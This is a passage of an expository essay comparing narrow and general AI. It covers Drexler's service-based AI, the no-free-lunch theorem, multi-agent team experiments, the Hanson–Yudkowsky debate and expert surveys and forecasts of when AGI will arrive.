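| Scoring | The predictions and the limits | The five best designs and their trade-offs |

The town picks a design, or it revises its wishes and the cycle starts again. The services that develop the design tools use experience from finished bridges. None of the five services has a goal beyond its own output, which Drexler considered an important safety advantage. He expected real systems to divide the work more finely, because designing an aircraft structure takes different methods from designing a chip.

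Some services in the table are much harder to build than others. Simulation is ordinary engineering software, but the conversation service has to detect that the town forgot to mention floods, which requires broad knowledge of bridges, rivers and people. Drexler allowed for this, arguing that a service can draw on very broad knowledge and still perform one bounded task, as an ideal translator would. No system had that breadth of knowledge in 2019. Language models later came much closer, and could also do many of the other jobs in the table.

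### The no-free-lunch theorem

Drexler's case for specialising is mostly practical. He notes that companies divide their labour and that organic chemistry has little to do with customer relations. There is also a mathematical argument, based on the no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that no search method is better than any other on average across all possible problems.

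An example with three boxes shows why. Each of boxes A, B and C either holds a prize (1) or is empty (0), so there are 2³ = 8 possible arrangements. A program opens one box at a time until it finds a prize.

| Contents of A, B, C | Boxes opened, starting from A | Boxes opened, starting from C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no prize | no prize |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
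| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods open 11 boxes in total over the seven arrangements that contain a prize, or about 1.6 on average. No other order does better, because when all eight arrangements count equally, the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others. The general statement is

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over all possible problems f, a₁ and a₂ are any two methods that never look in the same place twice, and P is the probability that a method sees the values d in its first m looks.

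In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to argue against any definition of AGI that covers every task a computer could perform. They also argue that a system dividing a fixed amount of energy E equally among n tasks has only E/n for each, which approaches zero as n grows, so a specialist should do better on its own task. Their example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. They think their argument is compatible with Sutton's bitter lesson, because even if more computation reduces the need to build in knowledge about proteins, a system would still gain from working only on proteins.

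### Real problems share structure

The theorem gives every problem equal weight, but in the real world some problems occur more often than others. Suppose that whenever a box has a prize, every box to its right has one too. Only four arrangements are then possible. If there is a prize, a search starting at C finds one on the first attempt, while a search starting at A takes two attempts on average. Real problems have similar regularities. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and contracts follow the same grammar as recipes. A method that exploits such regularities can beat another on nearly every task people care about without contradicting the theorem.

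The energy argument has a similar weakness, since it assumes that work on one task contributes nothing to the others. Suppose that fifty language tasks each need the same 100 units of training in grammar and general facts, plus 1 unit specific to the task. Training fifty specialists from scratch would take 50 × 101 = 5,050 units, but one general model would need only 100 + 50 = 150. These numbers are invented, but most of the competitive dedicated translators in the translation contests did build on shared training, as they were language models with extra training.

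Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but they warn of "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for a network's capacity and make it worse at each. Researchers have to find out by experiment which effect is stronger, and the answer varies. Broad training has worked very well for language and mathematics, but Stockfish still plays chess far better than any general-purpose model.

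Specialisation can also develop inside one network. In a "mixture of experts", a learned selector activates only a few of the network's many small subnetworks for each piece of text. Drexler describes a 2017 translation system with thousands of these subnetworks, which came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning although nobody assigned them roles. This suggests that dividing labour is efficient, as Drexler believes, along with Goldfeder and colleagues. But developers train the subnetworks together as parts of one model, and a client couldn't use one of them as a separate service.

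### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we overlook our blind spots because we can't perceive them. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him. Bats navigate by echoes far better than people do.

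Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis calls the brain general in the weaker sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that within realistic limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

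They are right about the fraction, and the same is true of any machine. A rule that turns the answers to 40 yes/no questions into a single yes or no must cover 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, so there are 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion such rules. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, so it can represent almost none of them. But almost all of these rules are patternless lists that nobody would need. Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with the range of things people can do, and whether one system can cover that range doesn't depend on whether the range counts as "general".

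Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outperform people at any human task, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. Their proposal is closer to Drexler's than to a collection of fixed specialists, because both proposals involve specialised products and require something that can produce a new specialist for almost any purpose.

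### Ngo's objection

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Drexler's approach would be overtaken. He distinguished systems that developers optimise for each task from systems that learn broadly and then handle new tasks with little or no further training. He gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 as examples of the second kind.

Ngo expected task-by-task training to work well wherever data are plentiful, and thought it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first. His counterexample was the job of a chief executive. Choosing a strategy or deciding whom to hire depends on many things, such as the industry, the company's culture and its competitors. Reinforcement learning often needs billions of practice steps, and nobody can simulate running a company or collect data from real careers on that scale. A machine would therefore have to transfer skills from other tasks, as people do, since humans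 did not evolve to run companies.

Drexler could reply that a chief executive's job also divides into services. One service could propose strategies and another could draft speeches, while a person kept the final decision, which is how he expected organisations to use AI. The disagreement is about how well such work can be split into separate tasks. If every task requires an understanding of the whole company, each service needs abilities nearly as broad as the executive's.

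Events have mostly favoured Ngo. At the mathematical olympiad, general-purpose models overtook DeepMind's specialised provers within a year. Drexler wrote in 2023 that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but that language models had shown that one general technology could provide many. He added that general models are easy to adapt to focused roles. Aidoc, for example, made its scan reader from a foundation model. Drexler's forecast about AI research has held up better. Llama 3 rated web pages for training other models, and AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training. Each automated one part of AI research without any system rewriting itself, though general models did the work.

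Some people prefer narrow tools. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, for example, argues that developers should build powerful tools under human control instead of AGI.

### General models that call tools

Developers ended up combining the two approaches, with a general model at the centre and specialised programs around it. They give the model a written description of each tool, including its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this step as

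hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, αₜ, oₜ),

where hₜ is the record so far, αₜ is the model's request, oₜ is the tool's answer, and f adds the new pair to the record. The model then reads the longer record and decides what to do next. A system that works in this way is often called an agent.

Suppose the host of the dinner for Ann, Ben and Cy describes the guests' quarrels in an email. The model turns the email into logical conditions and sends them to a SAT solver. The solver returns "Ben and Cy", and the model writes a polite reply. The model is needed because the solver can't read the email, and using the solver means the model doesn't have to search for the answer itself. Drexler anticipated this too, predicting that neural networks would use conventional software for physical models and symbolic mathematics, much as people do.

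A general model can also pass work to other models, as GPT-5's router did when it sent routine questions to a cheaper one. The main difference from CAIS is that most of the breadth of today's assistants comes from a single trained model, whereas Drexler expected it to come from the number of services. Tools mainly add exact calculation, current information and the ability to operate other software.

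### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived the collective idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). According to their "patchwork AGI hypothesis", the ability to do everything people routinely do may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The agents would delegate work to whichever of them had the right skill or tool. People might also do narrow jobs for the network.

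Their example is a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work and writes the summary, agent B searches for news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue, and agent D runs code to analyse trends. They assume that no agent could produce the report alone. The example is dated, because one assistant with search and a code interpreter can now do all four jobs. The economic argument is stronger. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies have a reason to keep cheaper specialists and build software that directs work to them. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's common format for connecting models to tools and data, make this easier.

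Drexler imagined developers assembling services on purpose, whereas Tomašev and colleagues worry about a patchwork of systems that nobody planned. It could form gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces better software for distributing tasks. People might not notice, since no single system would pass a test for AGI. They therefore propose watching for networks that regularly solve problems no member could solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general.

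Several papers take related positions. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, point out that no single model leads on every benchmark, and argue on theoretical grounds for coordinating agents with different strengths. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that many AGI agents working together might become superintelligent. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that millions of separate expert modules would count as general intelligence even without any organising principle. Such an "archipelago" has the same weakness as Chollet's lookup table, because it lacks Drexler's service for making new services.

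### Do teams of agents outperform single agents?

Nobody seems to have tested the patchwork hypothesis directly, but several experiments test its premise that agents can achieve more together than alone. In the largest controlled comparison, Kim and colleagues tried 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with equal computing budgets.

| Task | Best or worst result for a team | Change from a single agent |
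|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Team with a coordinator | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Team whose members talk to one another directly | +9.2% |
| Step-by-step planning in a game | Agents working independently | −70.0% |

Financial analysis, the example in the patchwork paper, divides well into parts that agents can work on separately. In the planning game, each step depends on the ones before it, and every type of team did at least 39% worse than a single agent. Teams have to divide a fixed budget, and their members exchange summaries that leave things out. Independent agents also amplified errors 17.2 times by the researchers' measure, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work.

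Teams helped less when the single agent was already good. In the researchers' statistical model, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at P ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to about 45% of tasks solved. If this holds generally, teams will be worth less as models improve, the opposite of what the patchwork hypothesis needs. But the statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so 45% is a rule of thumb.

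Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested that rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each team had a coordinator, a database agent and a policy adviser, all built from the same model. On average, teams scored 28 percentage points lower than a single agent. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, they scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a spending limit, a team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

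Yang and Shi disclose a serious flaw in the team's design. The coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent did not exactly follow about three quarters of its orders to change a record. A better-designed team might have done much better. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, with teams helping on some tasks, such as those that involve too much material for one agent to hold at once.

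A much larger group did worse still. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted 2,158 very hard exam questions on MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents, and looked for correct answers in the replies. The replies contained the right answer to 0.14% of the questions, while GPT-5.2 alone answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. The main reason was that 98.4% of the posts got no reply. On the 35 questions that did get one, the group scored 8.6%, compared with 14.3% for GPT-5.2 alone and 20.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone.

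An easier task showed that the agents could cooperate. The researchers posted simple arithmetic problems and scattered the necessary facts over several comments. Of the 103 posts, 93 got no reply, but 11 of the 12 attempted answers were correct. MoltBook therefore shows that having many agents isn't enough to produce collective intelligence. It is a poor test of a patchwork, in which agents would be assigned roles or paid for their answers.

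Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is better evidence that organisation matters, because the copies of Claude succeeded only once they shared a map of the work. Those copies, like the teams of Yang and Shi, all ran on one general-purpose model, so their success shows that coordination can work but not that narrow systems add up to a general one. A direct test would compare a network of different specialists, none of them a general-purpose model, with its best member on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks.

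## What progress on narrow tasks tells forecasters about general AI

When an AI system masters a difficult task, people often conclude that general AI has come closer. Bostrom's claim about shared components gives them a reason, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Narrow systems keep getting better at their tasks.
2. Some of their components carry over to general systems.
3. Progress on narrow tasks therefore brings general AI nearer.

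Hardly anyone disputes that narrow systems improve. The record on carry-over is mixed, since the transformer moved from translation into general-purpose models while Deep Blue's chess knowledge stayed in chess. But even when a component carries over, the conclusion follows only if general AI was waiting for that component. Suppose a general system needs several abilities and researchers work on all of them at once. It will then take as long as the slowest:

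T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ),

where Tᵢ is the time until ability i is ready. If search takes 5 years and long-term memory takes 12, then T is 12 years, and a breakthrough that halves the time for search leaves T unchanged.

Forecasters rarely know which ability is the slowest. They can still learn something from a narrow success by asking how much more likely it was if general AI is near than if it is far off. Bayes' theorem, which the junk-mail filter also uses, then gives

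odds after = odds before × P(success | near) / P(success | far).

A forecaster starts with a 20% chance that general AI is near, or odds of 1 to 4, and then sees a program succeed at a narrow task. If that success was twice as likely with general AI near as with it far off, the odds become 1 to 2 and the chance rises to 33%. If it was equally likely either way, the chance stays at 20%. Faster chips would have let some program beat Kasparov eventually whether or not general AI was near, so Deep Blue's victory should have changed forecasts of general AI very little.

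### The first-step fallacy

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. One is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Bar-Hillel. People who commit it assume that researchers have been moving along a single line towards AI since their first programs, so they count every improvement, however trivial, as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing taller trees would bring the monkey slightly closer to the moon but would never lead to a rocket.

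The early history of AI gives this objection plenty of support. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Dreyfus thought they had overlooked the obstacle of common sense. Mitchell adds that the names of tests can mislead, since a program that beats people on a "reading comprehension" test may have learned statistical shortcuts that work only on that test.

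One of Mitchell's examples now counts against her argument. Besides Deep Blue and IBM's quiz program Watson, she cites GPT-3, then about a year old, which someone had called a "step toward general intelligence". That description has held up well, because GPT-3's successors translate, write software, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games without instructions.

The first-step fallacy is still a fallacy even if some improvements on narrow tasks are steps toward general AI, because Dreyfus objected to counting every improvement as a step. Forecasters need a way to tell which improvements are steps, and one good sign is that a single trained system gained abilities its developers had not specifically trained. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but couldn't play draughts. GPT-2 learned a little French even though OpenAI had tried to remove French from its training text. Changing the superficial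 details of a task, as researchers did when they put random names into planning problems, helps to detect shortcuts.

The objection still applies to abilities that have not improved along with the others, such as storing long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4. If the lack of that ability is what is holding back general AI, gains in other abilities don't help much in predicting when general AI will arrive.

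### Hanson and Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". The answer depended largely on what general intelligence is made of. Hanson expected it to need many specialised parts and a lot of accumulated knowledge, which many companies would supply to one another. Yudkowsky thought a few simple, powerful methods could be enough.

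AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from its own games, reopened the argument. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that DeepMind had discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and ended up with a stronger player. On Hanson's view, such knowledge should have protected the field from sudden gains. DeepMind had also pulled far ahead without buying components from anyone, using a simpler design than the earlier AlphaGo's. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, and that he too would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

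Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that outperform people on particular problems, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. The limited number of tools available so far had not brought anyone close to human-level AI, and he saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last one needed. Most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and its builders spend most of their effort managing the complexity. He had estimated that at past rates of progress, AI might need centuries to reach human level, averaged over all fields. He thought the best evidence would be how complex the most broadly capable systems turned out to be.

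They disagreed about P(success | far) in the formula above. Hanson would expect an occasional striking success with a simple method even if general AI were centuries away, so he hardly changed his forecast. Yudkowsky thought such a success would be surprising if general AI were far away.

Language models provided the kind of evidence Hanson preferred. A few years later, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on Yudkowsky's essay that much the same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard transformer with a lot of computing power beat many specialised methods without further training. These models are much better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than AlphaGo Zero was, because they are broad and their design is still simple, with no separately written modules for French, arithmetic and programming.

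Hanson's position looks stronger on accumulated knowledge. Language models learn from trillions of words that people wrote, although AlphaGo Zero needed no knowledge from people. The debate treated simple methods and accumulated content as alternatives, but language models use both. No single project has left the rest of the world behind either, since the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

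In *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson asked people who think AI software is special to compile a dataset of software projects showing that some AI programs have a wider economic scope than other software, are more general, and improve in larger jumps. The request is reasonable, since people remember AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 because they were striking, and a forecaster would also want to know about the methods that produced little progress.

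### Bostrom's forecasts about Go and language

In 2012 the best Go programs played at the level of a 6-dan amateur and were improving by about one dan, or rank, a year. Bostrom wrote that at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years after his book came out and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, a year after that.

Bostrom's trend described programs that relied on tree search and random playouts, and it ended when DeepMind added neural networks. Extrapolation works while engineers keep refining one method, but it does little to predict when a better one will turn up. Bostrom allowed for this elsewhere in the chapter, where he noted that a surprisingly simple algorithm had been enough for expert chess and speculated that the same might be true of general reasoning. He compared this to the sun-centred model of the planets replacing an increasingly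 complicated earth-centred one.

He also reported a common view that understanding language as well as an adult does is an "AI-complete" problem, about as hard as building human-level AI. On this view, anyone who solved it would already have a machine that could do every other mental task people can do, or would be "but a very short step" away from one.

Language models have partly confirmed this. Training on text produced far more breadth than training on chess, Go or medical images, so language was a better narrow task to watch than the games that got most of the attention. But in 2025 GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and only 57% overall. A defender of the old view could say that GPT-5 lacked an adult's understanding of language, because that includes remembering last week's conversation. But if full understanding of language includes every other mental ability, the claim is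 true by definition and cannot help anyone forecast.

### What the surveys asked

To forecast human-level AI, Bostrom relied on surveys of four groups of experts. Their combined median estimates were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom thought the experts gave too little weight to later dates.

Vincent Müller and Bostrom's paper on these surveys, reissued online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), also gives averages. The average year for the 50% mark was 2081, 41 years later than the median. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the average up.

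Later surveys set different standards for the machine.

| Survey | What the AI must do | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups cited by Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Nearly all non-physical professional tasks, better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

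The experts gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, so the fact that nobody had built it by then is only weak evidence against their forecast. The 2040 forecast is still unresolved.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how much wording affects forecasts. AI Impacts defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, without help, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. The median forecasts were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, although one would expect the dates to be close because occupations consist of tasks.

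*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says the gap exists because full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But the survey's definition requires only that such machines could be built. Respondents may have assumed that adoption was required anyway, or thinking about whole jobs may have brought to mind difficulties that "every task" did not. Either way, two nearly equivalent questions produced answers 69 years apart, so no single date from this survey deserves much confidence. The review also reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and models based on computing power.

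In the newest large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

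The 50% chance by 2050 is conditional, which is easy to overlook. The condition itself has an 80% chance of being met, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057. These figures are approximate, since medians from a group of people can't strictly be multiplied.

Bostrom observed that since the 1940s people had usually predicted intelligent machines in about twenty years, and that the date had receded by one year per year. The median forecasts in the 2023 and 2026 surveys were both 24 years ahead. The two surveys used different standards, which may partly explain why the expected date stayed equally far away.

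### Forecasts of narrow progress, scored

Experts have underestimated progress on narrow tasks, unlike Simon and Shannon, who were too optimistic. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his own and other people's forecasts against about 18 months of results.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
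| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task a model completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

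The mathematics forecast was off by 28 years. The outcome in the table is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Less than a year before, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

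Todd blames his early misses partly on a faster trend that began in 2024. He did not know whether it would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued.

Not every forecast underestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. These forecasters tended to work in AI and to expect human-level AI by 2040, so they may have accepted the new trend sooner than others. According to Todd, forecasters were also mostly right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

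All the technical measures in the table are narrow, so these errors show that people are bad at predicting narrow progress, but not that they are equally wrong about AGI. Between the summer of 2025 and May 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their average expectation of AI's impact by 2040 only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. They evidently regarded nine months of surprises on benchmarks as weak evidence about AI's broader impact. But they answered before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn, and since they were so far off about mathematics, they might be wrong about AI's impact too.

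### From coding tasks to a date

Some forecasters turn narrow progress into a date explicitly, which makes their assumptions easier to examine. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. They start from the time horizon in the table, which the evaluator METR measures by how long a task takes a human expert. If the horizon is h₀ now and doubles every D months, the time until it reaches H is

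t = D × log₂(H / h₀).

In May 2026 METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If replacing the engineers takes a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double 9.3 times. That would take 37 months at Kokotajlo's estimated doubling time of 4 months, or 51 months at the earlier estimate of 5.5 months. Raising the requirement to three working years would add only about 6 months at the faster pace.

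Kokotajlo and colleagues use a more complicated model, in which growth can speed up. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought the horizon was doubling faster, and he had lowered the requirement from three years to one because a new AI model impressed him.

The doubling time is measured, but the required horizon is largely a guess. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. If no length of software task amounts to doing an engineer's job, extrapolating the horizon commits the first-step fallacy, and the formula gives a precise date for something else. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, which is closer to what they want to predict.

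Forecasting when AI will automate coding is very different from forecasting its effects on the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish better AI methods from the products built on them and from people's adoption of those products. Each develops at its own pace, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. Benchmark scores can jump in a year without contradicting this forecast. But their forecast would be a poor guide to how quickly AI changes work inside AI companies, where the people who build a new model can start using it immediately.

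### The "unified" clause on Metaculus

A forecasting question about general AI needs a rule for deciding when it has happened, and a list of tasks is not enough. Someone could satisfy a list by putting one narrow program for each task into the same package. The forecasting site Metaculus closes this loophole in its question about "weakly general" AI. A qualifying system has to do all of the following:

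- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person by exchanging text
- answer at least 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test
- learn to explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

It must also be a single "unified" system. Metaculus says such a system could, for example, describe how it solved a mathematics problem or report on its progress while playing the game. A network trained only on Atari games could not do that, and attaching it to a chatbot would not help. Drexler's collection of services might pass every test on the list and still not count, unless its parts were integrated well enough to discuss one another's work.

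Under the clause, separate narrow successes cannot resolve the question, but the clause is hard to apply to assistants that use tools. If a language model writes a program that trains a separate network to play the game, and then comments on its play, it is debatable whether the two count as one system. In December 2025 the question was still open, and about 1,700 forecasters collectively expected a system to qualify in October 2027. Language models had probably met the mathematics and pronoun requirements by then, so the remaining task was mainly to meet those and the other two requirements in one system.

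### From mathematics to AI research

The advance in mathematics has revived the question of whether progress on narrow tasks predicts progress toward general AI. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as the following year, as AI speeds up research, which could become a runaway loop.

The argument that AI will progress at AI research as it has at mathematics is stronger than the arguments people made from Deep Blue, because some of the mathematics came from general-purpose models such as Claude rather than from a machine built only for that task. Whether the progress will extend to AI research depends on how similar the two kinds of work are. A proof checker can verify a proof reliably with little computation, so a model can make thousands of attempts. Some AI research, such as making a program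 run faster, is similarly easy to test. Other parts require expensive experiments or judgement about which questions are worth asking. Epoch's research tasks showed that current models are still weak at such judgements.

The mathematical results also provide little evidence about whether models can learn on the job, because a model can prove a theorem without remembering what it did last week. In a 2025 essay, written before these results, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave models' inability to learn this way as a reason to expect slower progress than many people in AI did. The AI researcher Ege Erdil has also argued for longer timelines than most people at AI companies expect.

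Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has for years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. By his standard, AGI must be able to do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is a much lower bar than outperforming nearly all professionals. His forecasting record is unusually long. In 2008, when most AI systems could do only one thing, he predicted that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. Mitchell recalls this prediction in her paper on overconfident forecasts. If AI meets his standard by 2028, the 2008 forecast will have been off by only a few years.
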